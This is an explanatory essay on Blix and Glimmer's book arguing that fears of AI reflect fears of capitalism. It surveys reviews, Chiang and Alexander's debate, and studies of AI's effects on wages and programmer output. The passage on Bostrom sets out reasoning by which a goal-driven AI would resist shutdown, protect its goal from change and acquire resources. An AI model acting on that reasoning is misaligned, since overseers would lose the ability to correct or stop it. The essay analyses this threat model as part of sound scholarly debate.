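# Blix and Glimmer's "Why We Fear AI": the argument that fears of AI are fears of capitalism

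## The book, its authors and the question it asks

*Why We Fear AI: On the Interpretation of Nightmares* (2025), by Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, is a short work of political theory about the stories people tell about artificial intelligence, especially those in which machines seize control or wipe out humanity. Blix and Glimmer suspect that many of these stories are really about capitalism, and that business owners and their employees recognise different things in the same story. They write about "why people react to AI as they do" and do not try to forecast what AI will be able to do.

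Blix is a cognitive scientist in New York who studies syntax, the structure of sentences. In a podcast interview, Convergence's *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, he says technical curiosity drew him to AI when language programs began to do things a linguist could not ignore, and that he turned to its politics over the following years. Glimmer is a computer scientist who does machine-learning research for industry in Germany. Common Notions, a small left-wing press with addresses in Brooklyn and Philadelphia, published the book on March 11, 2025. On its page for Blix and Glimmer's *Why We Fear AI*, the press calls both authors "industry insiders", which fits Glimmer better than Blix.

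The book has two parts and five chapters. Part I opens with "Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence", which sets out the core of the theory in fewer than ten pages. "Resistance Is Futile: There Is No Alternative" follows at nearly fifty pages. Cayden Mak, who hosts the interview with Blix, describes a history that runs from the transistor radio, which its owner could take apart and reassemble, to today's chips with their huge numbers of transistors. Blix says this part follows technology as it becomes less and less comprehensible, to the point where even AI researchers do not know how their models work. The book connects that history with neoliberalism, the policy and outlook, dominant since about 1980, that leaves as much as possible to markets. Part II turns to what AI does now, with a chapter on oppression and control, one on the economy ("On Summoning Demon Gods"), and one on professionals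 ("Which Side Are You On"). A reader's commentary, Working Library's *why we fear ai*, quotes the opening page of the economic chapter, where Blix and Glimmer tie the promise of higher productivity to two other purposes, automating management and lowering wages.

Blix and Glimmer write to persuade people who work for a living. They warn that if those who profit from the present order get to interpret fears of AI, everyone else may end up fighting imaginary enemies. In *Response to Villarreal on AI* (2025), a reply to a reviewer, they wrote that one of their goals was also to provide an accessible introduction to materialist theory, the tradition after Karl Marx that explains ideas and institutions by how people produce things and who owns the means of producing them.

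### From extinction warnings to a question about their audience

The introduction starts with worries that are easy to understand. Screenwriters and actors struck in 2023 and won contractual limits on the use of AI. American dockworkers struck in 2024 and demanded limits on automation. Blix and Glimmer contrast these with far graver warnings. An article in *Time* gave the death of everyone on Earth as the most likely result of AI development. The philosopher David Chalmers called the worst case terrifying. In 2023 the heads of three of the largest AI companies, together with academics, billionaires, former presidents and at least two people who have since won Nobel Prizes, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

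These people fear existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whom Blix and Glimmer quote, uses the term more loosely to mean "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", a definition that would include an ordinary war.

Blix and Glimmer find the technology itself rather dull compared with such warnings. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible text, and they describe the methods behind it as statistics, which are useful and sometimes impressive but "hardly the stuff of nightmares". They don't think a machine is frightening simply because it talks. The ship's computer in *Star Trek* understands spoken commands, and neither the crew nor the viewers are afraid of it. This argument is hasty, because how a program works internally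 is a separate matter from what it can do, and calling the methods statistics won't reassure anyone who believes these systems are dangerous. But Blix and Glimmer are looking for the source of the fear, and at this point they set aside the question of whether it is well founded.

Their next candidate is marketing. If a product might destroy humanity, it must be very powerful, and a buyer or investor may hope to harness that power. Blix and Glimmer's chief exhibit is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At a venture capital conference in 2023 he described a best case almost too good to talk about and a bad case that was "lights out for all of us". OpenAI says that it is trying to build artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the authors assume that a speaker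 at such an event has possible investors in mind. Frightening talk has a second use for the seller, on this account. Next to the survival of the species, the harms AI already does look small, among them energy use, lost livelihoods, discrimination, mass surveillance and faked images. (Researchers have since run experiments on whether extinction warnings do draw attention away from present harms.)

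Blix and Glimmer accept much of this, but they object that marketing explains only why someone like Altman would tell frightening stories. It doesn't explain why so many newspapers print them, or why people with nothing to sell find them gripping. Blix and Glimmer's list of worried people includes Chalmers and the pope, neither of whom sells a chatbot.

Blix and Glimmer build on a remark by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suggested in an interview that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and more exactly about how capitalism will use technology against us. What these fears are about then depends on who "us" is. Blix and Glimmer use "capital" to mean assets such as money, machines or patents that their owners use to make a profit and so gain more assets. A class is a group defined by its place in the economy, above all by whether its members live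 from owning such assets or from working for pay. Schmidt, who has funded companies that make AI weapons, is far more likely to use technology on other people than to have them use it on him. Blix and Glimmer conclude that if Chiang is right, Schmidt and a dockworker must fear different things, even when the story that frightens them is the same.

The inference holds if Chiang is right, but he offered an observation, and the introduction adds no argument for it. The introduction also leaves out a simpler possibility, that a billionaire and a dockworker might both fear extinction because both have heard the case that AI could cause it and find it plausible.

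Some versions of the thesis are more cautious than others, and the cautious version is the one worth testing. Chiang made the claim about "most" fears of AI. At the end of the first chapter, Blix and Glimmer call their view "a suspicion" and say that speculation about future superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) is *often* speculation about AI as capital. In the publisher's description, the fears are "actually" about capitalism, without this caution. On his page for the book, Blix calls the title "a little tongue in cheek".

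"Displaced anxiety" is a handy summary of that version, but the phrase is not Blix and Glimmer's. In Sigmund Freud's theory, displacement moves a feeling from its real object to a substitute. The subtitle plainly recalls Freud's *The Interpretation of Dreams*, yet neither his name nor the word "displacement" appears in the introduction or the first chapter. There Blix and Glimmer write of "identification", meaning that people conflate two things, and of "anthropomorphizing" capitalism, or imagining an economic system as a person.

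### Why the authors do not stop at "hype"

Blix and Glimmer returned to the marketing explanation, less patiently, after the book appeared. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they define hype as "a lie of exaggeration", a promise that a tool can do something it cannot. Calling AI hype is therefore a technical complaint. They object that a tool may fail technically and still do exactly what its user wants.

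Their main example is Catch and Revoke, a US State Department programme that, they write, uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech runs against the government's foreign policy. Such software will misread plenty of posts, but Blix and Glimmer think the department wants more deportations and less speech of a certain kind, and neither aim requires much accuracy. A visa cancelled by mistake still serves the aim of more deportations, and mistakes may even help suppress speech. In the interview with Convergence, Blix says people can get around a censor who bans known words by using euphemisms, but if nobody can predict the censor's judgements, they stay silent about anything near the subject.

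The point about unpredictability is good and holds whatever the officials intend. The claim about their aims is harder to establish. Blix and Glimmer base it on how officials acted when immigration agents came for Mahmoud Khalil over a cancelled student visa, learned that he was a permanent resident and arrested him anyway. This is evidence that officials did not mind one particular error, but it is much weaker evidence about why the department uses the software. Blix and Glimmer grant that someone there may honestly believe the software is accurate, but they think this makes no difference. That is fair when assessing what the programme does to people, but less fair when assessing its purpose.

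Blix and Glimmer argue that an employer who tells staff that AI could replace them gains bargaining power from the possibility alone. A tool that does a slightly worse job at a far lower price can also displace people who do it well, just as cheap furniture and fast fashion took customers from better makers. They therefore expect even mediocre AI products to cause deskilling, which means changing a job so that the employer no longer has to pay for skilled labour.

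People who complain about hype also focus on the wrong victim. A false sales pitch wrongs the buyers, who in this case are employers and the investors behind them. Anyone who treats exaggeration as the main offence in effect treats the boss as a fellow victim of the software company. Blix and Glimmer instead tell workers that "you're the target of the threat", and they have no wish to save venture capitalists from bad investments.

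All of this is compatible with the marketing explanation, as Blix acknowledges. He tells Convergence that the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, two prominent critics of AI hype, are "totally correct" that much of the talk is a strange kind of advertising. It bothers him, though, that listeners hear "hype" and take away "just hype". Blix and Glimmer describe language models as so-so products, a description that dates quickly, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because a tool that did the work well would only make the threat of replacement more credible.

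### Three claims to keep apart

Blix and Glimmer move between the stories about AI and the economics of AI, and Blix says the book deals with both at once. Their argument is easier to assess when split into three claims, because evidence for one may not support another.

"Why We Fear AI" makes three claims. The first is that stories of runaway AI resonate because they match what people already live through under capitalism, and that they match it differently for owners, managers and workers. Surveys of who fears what could count for or against this. The second is that employers use AI to cheapen skills, hold down wages and automate supervision. Wage and employment figures bear on this claim, and someone could accept it fully while thinking that it has nothing to do with people's fears of AI. The third is that the fear of extinction is mistaken. Blix and Glimmer seldom argue for this directly,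 but they imply it when they urge readers to fight "not imaginary future AI overlords, but the capitalist structure".

The claim about audiences does not justify a word as strong as "imaginary", because a story can catch on by reminding people of their boss and still be true. Equally, if advanced AI proved as dangerous as the signatories of the 2023 statement fear, Blix and Glimmer could still be right about why so many people had been ready to listen.

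### Reception

The book's audience is mostly on the left. Three academics endorsed it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor praised its account of how AI and capitalism together "deskill and devalue humans", and Nick Couldry, who writes on data and power, called the book "disturbing and unsettling". Jathan Sadowski, co-host of the technology podcast *This Machine Kills*, liked its framing and noted that people fear AI in many ways that contradict one another. Endorsements don't show that the argument is right, but the framing Sadowski liked does separate the book from other left-wing criticism of AI.

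Blix has since explained the argument on several podcasts, including Sadowski's and *Half the Answer #11* (2025), from Liberal Currents, a liberal rather than socialist magazine. Iffy Books' *Neo-Luddite Reading Group* (2025) met online in May to discuss the book. Almost a year later, another group invited Blix to speak. The organiser's newsletter, AI Skeptics Reading Group's *Why We Fear AI, a conversation with Hagen Blix (and stickers)* (2026), emphasised his point that AI can be used to browbeat people into accepting lower wages whether or not it works. A Working Library also discussed the passages on productivity and pay. Activists and sympathetic readers seem to have taken up the book's economic argument more than its discussion of nightmares.

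The most searching public review came from the book's own political tradition. Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, written for the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, recommended the book and judged it "likely as good as it gets" for left-wing theory of its type. He credited Blix and Glimmer with knowing how the technology works, which he finds rare in the genre. But he complained that they rely on familiar ideas, show little curiosity about what might be new in AI, and never take seriously the large body of writing in which people worried about runaway AI explain why. Blix and Glimmer replied in August 2025 that the review had left them "somewhat confused", since its praise and objections seemed to them hard to reconcile.

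Matthew Kirschenbaum reviewed the book for the journal *Critical Inquiry*. In the passage that Common Notions reprints, he calls it perhaps the first to propose "a real structural homology" between AI and capitalism, a similarity in how the two are built. Blix and Glimmer argue for this similarity in their opening chapter, which begins with an oil well.

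## How the pursuit of profit comes to look like a machine with a will

Blix and Glimmer introduce the example of the oil well through a puzzle about climate change. People have gained the power to heat the whole planet and seem unable to stop using it, though hardly anyone wants the result. Blix and Glimmer compare this with *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the Goethe poem that Disney turned into a cartoon, in which an apprentice enchants some brooms to fetch water and can't make them stop. But they note that the brooms really come to life, whereas an oil well has only ever run because people run it. So if the well seems to have a will of its own, the reason must be how people organise themselves around it.

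### The well that must keep pumping

Blix and Glimmer think it is only half right to attribute the machine's apparent will to the directors, who decide how much oil the workers at the well pump. In the interview with Convergence, Blix imagines an ExxonMobil chief executive who reads up on climate change and decides to leave the oil in the ground. Expected profits fall, the share price plummets, and the shareholders vote the chief executive out and appoint someone who will drill. Blix says the same thing would happen again with different shareholders.

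The pressure for profit acts like a will, but no particular person has to hold it. Blix and Glimmer call it "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's". They write that an oil well can extract oil as technology but must extract it as capital. It must do so only because it is an asset that has to earn a profit. If its owners needed no profit from it, the same well could stand idle.

In this argument, the apparent will results from a filter, as the stock market removes executives who would rather not drill. The strength of that will therefore depends on how well the filter works, which varies more than the chapter suggests. A founder who holds most of a company's votes, for example, can ignore its share price for years.

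Villarreal goes further and thinks it is a mistake, one that goes back to Marx, to personify capital by treating the pressure for profit as if it were a person's will. He argues that capitalists can collectively decide not to invest, provided they don't compete too hard with one another. Under neoliberalism, he says, they have done this and let industry decline. He accepts that firms are under pressure to automate and intensify production, and says that Blix and Glimmer mostly use the idea in this weaker sense.

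Villarreal's objection counts against Blix and Glimmer's statement that capital must keep growing or disappear. It is weaker against their ExxonMobil oil well example, because owners who hold back investment when returns look poor are still pursuing profit. To refute that example, Villarreal would need to show that owners gave up profit together and remained owners, and a lack of investment in factories doesn't show that.

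### Someone in charge, someone speaking

Blix and Glimmer take the next step of their argument from the British cultural critic Mark Fisher, who held that global capitalism has no centre and that this is "radically unthinkable". People may know that nobody runs the system and still feel that somebody must. Blix's favourite example is privatisation. A government sells the railways, the trains get worse, and passengers blame the government for something it no longer does. He says he has such feelings himself, even though he knows better.

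Fisher's illustration is weaker than he thinks. Passengers who blame the government may mean that it should not have sold the railways, which was a decision that particular people made. His idea fits better where nobody made such a decision, as when people ask who is keeping wages low across an entire economy.

For the other half of the argument, Blix and Glimmer turn to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It suggests that people can't help imagining a mind behind text, because that is how they understand one another. When a dinner guest asks whether you can pass the salt, you work out without noticing that they want the salt, not information about your abilities. Blix adds in the interview that if someone says they ate some of the cake, you infer that they didn't eat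 all of it, because you automatically consider what else they could have said. People make the same inferences about a chatbot's output, even when they know that no person wrote it.

Blix and Glimmer combine Fisher's idea of a will with no owner with Bender and her colleagues' idea of a text with no author. They argue that people draw on experience when they speculate about the future, and that the only technology people have experienced as autonomous is technology that somebody owns for profit. Once such a technology starts to talk, in their view, people treat the missing owner of the will and the missing author of the text as one being, and imagine a superintelligence with capital's drive for more.

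This hypothesis about psychology is ingenious, but the chapter doesn't test it. Anyone can reproduce the inference about the salt, which gives it better support than Fisher's claim, a critic's observation about a culture. When people imagine a domineering machine, they can also draw on tyrants, conquerors, slave revolts and jealous gods. Showing that the imagined machine's appetite comes from profit would require evidence that people who have lived under capitalism imagine such machines differently from people who haven't.

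### Paperclips

The chapter's main example is a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips turns nearly the whole Earth into them, which its makers had not foreseen. Blix and Glimmer read this as *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* moved into a factory. They say it ought to be a story about tools as capital and production for a "limitless drive to profit", but because the tool is superintelligent, readers blame the intelligence and miss the economics. Blix told Convergence that the paperclip machine sounds "oddly like the oil well", which is already at work.

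The example's history doesn't fit this reading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* about two decades before chatbots became popular, so the experience of a talking machine can't explain where it came from. At most, it can explain why so many people took to the story later. Bostrom chose paperclips as an arbitrary goal to show that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives". In his version, nobody is trying to sell paperclips, and the disaster starts when well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the system's goals.

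A company makes paperclips to sell them, so it would stop once nobody would buy more, and it would have no use for a planet without customers. Bostrom's machine resembles a corporation in pursuing one measure at the expense of everything else, but its measure is the number of paperclips rather than profit, so it would have reason to continue after a company had stopped.

The more serious difficulty is that the danger doesn't depend on paperclips either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could be extremely intelligent and care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a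 wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The reasoning, which does not involve money, starts with an agent whose goal extends into the future. The agent can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it values survival. It will also do more for the goal if it still has it, so it has a reason to prevent others from changing the goal. Matter, energy and computing power help with nearly any goal, so the agent has a reason to acquire them.

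A modest goal doesn't get rid of the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be quite certain that all 32 meet the specification, and another inspection would slightly reduce the chance of an error. If inspecting uses up nothing the agent cares about, and no other action promises more, then inspecting again has the higher expected value, however small that chance becomes. So the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources to test with. Blix and Glimmer trace the limitlessness of the story to the drive for profit, but in this example it comes from the agent's slight uncertainty about whether it has met a bounded goal.

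Bostrom allows that an agent may have little reason to expand if equally powerful rivals have left nothing to take, or if its technology makes expansion use more resources than it is worth. His argument also assumes a system that pursues a goal consistently across situations. How far real AI systems do so is a factual question that bears on whether the fear is justified. But none of these limits makes profit a necessary part of his argument.

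Some socialists accept the point. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, a forum post by a writer for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, explains the fear with an example from Stephen Hawking. People building a hydroelectric dam have no malice toward ants, but any ants living in the area to be flooded will drown. This would happen even if the dam were publicly owned.

### Chiang and Alexander had this argument first

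Most of this dispute predates the book by years. Ted Chiang's 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, started from Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that this AI does what every technology start-up would like to do: grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He asked why a machine clever enough to solve any problem never considers whether its project is a good idea. He answered that corporations already behave like this, because the people in charge can reflect in this way but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. He thought the technologists were sincere and had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

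In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agreed that capitalism resembles a superintelligent AI. He argued that evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and that a future superintelligence would be another optimiser that isn't human. But he objected to the conclusion Chiang drew from the resemblance. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, Alexander wrote, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and the other kind will never exist. If two things work in a similar way, the danger of one is no evidence that the other is harmless. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2018) also called Chiang's conclusion a non sequitur.

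Alexander also disputed the history. He traced the worry to Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and said that philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. If so, the worry can't have begun with technology executives describing themselves.

Chiang wrote that fears of AI don't "reflect a real threat", and that Google's DeepMind research division is nothing to worry about. Several of Alexander's readers were therefore too generous to Chiang when they said that Alexander had missed the point, and that Chiang had used the fear of AI to illuminate capitalism without arguing that AI is safe. Chiang's one argument about AI itself was that superintelligence is so vague a notion that it could take almost any form, including a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems. Bostrom's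 2012 paper is in effect an answer to that argument, because even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a use for the Earth's resources.

Blix and Glimmer's account is stronger than Chiang's in some respects. Chiang blamed the attitudes of billionaires and hoped that companies would have a change of heart, "not to abandon capitalism completely". If the oil well argument is right, that hope is idle, because a company chief who had a change of heart would lose the job. Blix and Glimmer also explain the fear by what everybody experiences under capitalism, so it matters little to their account that the theory began with an Oxford philosopher.

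I think a defender of the book can best answer Bostrom by asking who will build the machine, without disputing his reasoning. Bostrom's theses concern what a capable system would do once it had a goal. They don't cover who chooses the goal or how much care the builders take. Blix points out that large AI models cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to make, so, like the oil well, they have to make money. An AI company's chief who stopped work for safety's sake would face the same shareholders as the chief of ExxonMobil. A commenter on Alexander's post had similarly argued that the most likely builders of a dangerous AI are corporations seeking profit.

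A defender of the argument could add that the idea of a mind that maximises one quantity draws heavily on economics, and that readers may find it natural because they live among firms that pursue profit. That would help explain the story's appeal, though the idea might still be accurate.

If competition for profit makes people more likely to build a dangerous system carelessly, then capitalism is one of the causes of the danger, and people are right to fear the machine as well. Blix and Glimmer call the conflation of capital and superintelligence a "false identification". The chapter gives reasons to think that people confuse the two, but it doesn't show that only one of them is a threat.

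### Five parallels with neoliberalism

Chapter one deals with capitalism in general. In chapter two Blix and Glimmer ask why AI should remind people of capitalism in its recent form, and they find five parallels. Working Library's *Promises and perils* quotes the sentence near the end of the chapter that lists them: technology that nobody can comprehend, labour that nobody sees, enclosure, spreading bureaucracy, and the sense that there is no alternative. (When his host on Convergence asked for all five, Blix couldn't recall them and recommended the book.)

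Blix says it would be absurd to claim that you can use a hammer but have no idea how it works, yet people say this about computers all the time. The book's history of technology runs from the transistor radio to smartphones whose backs are "glued shut", in a passage that Villarreal quotes, and then to AI. AI's makers know the training procedure, in which the model guesses hidden words in a text trillions of times, but they don't know in any detail what the model has learned.

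People have grown used to trusting whoever understands the technology. Blix concludes that if the last experts no longer understand it, "maybe the AI is the only one who knows." That leaves people with only the machine to trust, and it can talk to them.

This argument conflates two kinds of ignorance. A manufacturer that glues a phone shut hides its workings from customers, but its engineers still know what is inside. A neural network is opaque even to its designers. Nobody decided to make it so, and a publicly owned network would be just as hard to read. Blix concedes to Convergence that some of this concealment would occur under any social order. Villarreal objects that a chatbot's outputs are perfectly intelligible, and that using one has taught him more than it has hidden from him. With a chatbot's help, he took a few days to write a program that turns web pages into electronic books,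 in a programming language he barely knew. He adds that well-funded research is making the models' internal workings more legible, and cites work published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Some of the opacity may therefore be temporary, but the fact that companies are doing this research shows that they consider the problem unsolved. An explanation of how one model handles a few tasks also won't automatically apply to its larger successors.

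A language model is made from things people wrote, and in the book's phrase it "metabolizes" that work into properties of a machine. The user sees a clever program and not the millions of writers behind it. Kirk similarly claims in the geography journal *Antipode* that people treat AI as autonomous and self-generating although it depends on past and present labour. This parallel directly supports chapter one, since a machine is easier to mistake for an agent when its human sources are out of sight.

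Enclosure means turning something held in common into private property, as landowners did with common land in England. Blix says the book began with the thought that AI companies had done this to the public text of the internet. Villarreal objects that the text is still there, and Blix and Glimmer admit this. People can still read their blog posts after a company uses them as training data, unlike villagers who lost their grazing when they were shut out of a common. Villarreal also thinks it odd for left-wing critics to rely on intellectual property.

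The enclosure metaphor still works if it refers to the value that companies extract from the text, and people well outside the radical press use it in that sense. Autor (2026), an economist reviewing a book by Maximilian Kasy on the control of AI, calls the metaphor "focal". Villarreal has a better argument against this version, which is that many models, including some of the most advanced, are open for anyone to use. Even then, part of what the public loses is control over future models. Someone who downloads a finished model can run and adapt it, but can't make its successor without the huge sums that Blix mentions, and the company may decide not to release that successor. Open models considerably weaken the charge of enclosure, but only for as long as companies keep releasing them.

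**Automated bureaucracy.** Jim Loter, who reviewed Blix and Glimmer on Goodreads in June 2025, explains this parallel in terms of responsibility. An AI system that turns down an application can't be blamed, and it shields the people who installed it. Blix and Glimmer also claim, in the passage Villarreal quotes, that such systems "share a common ancestry with neoliberal theory". The ancestor is Friedrich Hayek, the economist whose defence of markets inspired Margaret Thatcher. Hayek also wrote a work of theoretical psychology, *The Sensory Order*, and Blix mentions as a "fun fact" that the original paper on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, cites him. In that paper, *The Perceptron* (1958), Rosenblatt asked how a brain stores information and how that information affects behaviour.

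Hayek's market does resemble Rosenblatt's network, since both produce order from many small units with no one directing them. Barry Smith (1997) remarked that he might have called *The Connectionist Mind*, his paper on Hayek and cognitive science, "Artificial Intelligence and the Free Market Order". But citing Hayek's psychology doesn't commit anyone to his politics. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight Institute, traces a different lineage, starting from Herbert Simon, who regarded AI, economics and the study of administration as branches of a single science of human-made systems. On that view, AI resembles bureaucracies, markets and democracies because all of them process information.

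"There is no alternative" was Thatcher's slogan for free-market policy. Blix and Glimmer think that decades of hearing it have prepared people to believe that AI is inevitable too, and even that there may be no alternative to whatever the AI will want. Blix contrasts the authority of economists with that of climate scientists. The public mistakes the arrangements economists describe for laws of nature, although people could change them, while governments act as if the actual laws of nature that climate scientists describe were negotiable.

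Loter says that all five parallels work better as an account of how people talk about AI than of how AI operates, and that Blix and Glimmer tend to blur the difference. This criticism applies least to the parallel about inevitability, which is mostly about talk. The parallel even fits Bostrom, who wrote in 2003 that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later, and that the world will therefore have to take the gamble. He concluded that the safest course was to build it as soon as possible, with great care. Blix and Glimmer attribute the same excuse to the boardrooms of oil companies: "If we don't do it, someone else will."

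## Wages, skill and supervision: what the book says AI does to work

Blix and Glimmer think the same pressure for profit that keeps the oil well pumping leads employers to use AI to pay less for skill and cut the cost of supervision. Much of the theory comes from Harry Braverman, an American Marxist whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) described how managers take the knowledge of a job away from the people who do it. Blix tells Convergence that anyone who reads only one book about AI should probably read Braverman.

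### The machinist and the balance sheet

Blix's example of deskilling is the machinist who cuts complicated parts from a block of metal. The work required extreme precision, and people who could do it could demand good pay. From about the 1940s to the 1970s, machines took over more and more of it. With a computer-controlled tool, someone enters a three-dimensional model of the part, and the machine calculates the path its drill bits must follow. Machinists may still know how to cut the part, but they can no longer demand special pay for that knowledge because it is now built into the tool.

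He then considers how the change looks in a company's accounts. Suppose an item takes an hour to make and the worker earns $30 an hour. A new tool that halves the time cuts the labour cost to $15 per item. So does a tool that lets the company hire someone at $15 an hour who still takes the full hour. An owner who looks only at the cost per item has no reason to prefer one tool to the other, though the first halves the work needed to make the item and the second only lowers the worker's pay.

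The arithmetic is right, but Blix goes too far in saying that a faster tool and a wage cut look exactly the same to capital. Halving the time lets a company make twice as many items with the same staff, which a wage cut doesn't. A company with more orders than it can fill would therefore much prefer the faster tool. The example also leaves open who gets the saving. If the faster worker's pay rose to $40 an hour, the labour in each item would cost $20, and both sides would be better off. Whether that happens depends on the worker's bargaining power.

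Someone also has to build and program the new tool, and that person's skill becomes more valuable. Blix argues that a company will pay its toolmakers more only if it saves even more elsewhere, since nobody spends an extra $20 on one worker to save $15 on others. He concludes that workers as a whole get poorer while the gaps between them widen. The process then repeats. He says machinists once gained from other people's deskilling, before the computer-controlled tool deskilled them too, and that the people who build today's tools can expect the same.

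His conclusion about workers as a whole doesn't follow. An investment has to lower the cost of each item, but not necessarily the total wage bill. If the cheaper item sells in much larger numbers, the company may employ more people and pay some of them better.

Blix thinks AI extends this process to work that had escaped it. Nobody would build a special machine to write one letter or draw one illustration, so people who made one-off things were fairly safe. A general-purpose model can attempt all of these jobs, which puts nearly everyone who works with text or images in the machinist's position.

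### Supervision without a supervisor

Blix and Glimmer's main example of automated supervision is Amazon. As Blix describes it, software classifies video of warehouse workers and scores how fast and how well they stow goods. Managers used to score the workers themselves but now receive the scores from the software, so the people who supervised deskilled workers are losing part of their own job to a machine.

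In a passage that Villarreal quotes, Blix and Glimmer point out that Amazon automated the monitoring of stowers, the workers who put goods into storage, before it automated stowing itself. They say this is because stowing is harder to automate. Stowers have to know the storage rules and also handle real objects in real time, whereas someone judging their work needs to know only the rules. A job's rank in a company is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

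Others have described the same thing happening to supervisors. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Gent's *Cyberboss*, a book on management by software, supervisors find that their leadership has become secondary to the software's plan. A Working Library extends the point to the professions, where an employer may judge a software engineer by the number of code changes submitted or a doctor by changes in patients' blood pressure.

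Blix and Glimmer argue that inaccurate visa-screening software can still serve a state that wants to intimidate people. Villarreal agrees that governments and companies use AI to impose discipline, but he thinks the book gets sidetracked by errors that fall on minorities. If statistics can reveal an error, he argues, engineers will probably fix it once somebody pressures them. Critics who relied on the error would then have no answer to police facial recognition that is completely unbiased. He even expects governments to take up the complaint about errors to make surveillance look more humane.

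Villarreal is right about cases like the warehouse. Amazon wants its goods in the right place, so it has good reason to correct a faulty score, and a more accurate score would make the supervision tighter. But his reply assumes that someone presses for a correction, and Blix and Glimmer argue that in the visa programme, an agency that wants more deportations has little reason to make one. His criticism also mostly doesn't affect their objection to Amazon's system, which concerns the employer's power over the worker and would apply even if the score were perfect.

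### Worse, but much cheaper

Blix calls the competition from cheap, mediocre AI products "the IKEA or fast fashion model". He imagines an offer of 20% lower quality at an 80% lower price, and expects the middle of the market to disappear. The argument applies to translators and to public defenders, the lawyers American governments pay to represent poor defendants. The second case is more worrying because a defendant doesn't choose how much the government spends on the defence, whereas a client who gets a bad translation can pay more next time.

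They also expect wages to fall where productivity hasn't risen. A Working Library explains that a copywriter may keep a job because some clients still want a real writer, yet have to write more for less money because so many other people can now offer something similar. Deskilling in this sense happens to an occupation as a whole, so it can affect someone whose own work hasn't changed.

Blix and Glimmer apply similar reasoning to the "10x engineer", the programmer said to be worth ten ordinary ones. They write that the added value is "literally the wages that the other nine workers are no longer paid". This is true if the company wants only as much software as before, but a company that wants ten times as much would keep all ten engineers and give them the same tools.

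Villarreal disputes the prediction about quality and the account of how employers use AI. He thinks companies use it less to bring their least skilled workers up to standard than to speed up existing workers and employ fewer of them, which he grants is bad for labour. He also thinks AI can strengthen individual workers, since a persistent person with little free time can learn much faster with its help, as he did when he wrote his e-book program.

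If AI makes experience less valuable, beginners should gain most from it, and experienced workers' pay should fall towards that of beginners. But on Villarreal's account, experienced workers should gain at least as much as beginners, while the number of jobs shrinks.

### A company that doubled its output

Software development is a useful case because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month.

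The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave much smaller average effects that the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish from zero, though they think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

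People don't seem to have gamed the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests in general. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. This looks like the first half of Blix's balance-sheet example, in which the same person makes more in the same time.

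The results by seniority also fit Villarreal better than Blix and Glimmer. Starting to use AI raised output by about 27% among ordinary engineers, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among staff engineers, who rank above senior engineers. The differences weren't statistically significant, but ordinary engineers weren't catching up. He and colleagues note that earlier studies of writing and customer support found the largest gains among less experienced workers, so AI may well level skills in those jobs but not in programming.

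But the company doesn't seem to fit Villarreal's picture of a shrinking workforce either. Its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per developer doubled, which implies that more people were submitting code than before. Some may have been managers, whose output rose most and who had often written little code until AI made it easier.

As for quality, the share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of open-source projects, likewise found no evidence of a broad decline in code quality after the projects adopted AI. These results are only moderate evidence against a general prediction of worse products because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, a change can stay in place and still be hard to maintain.

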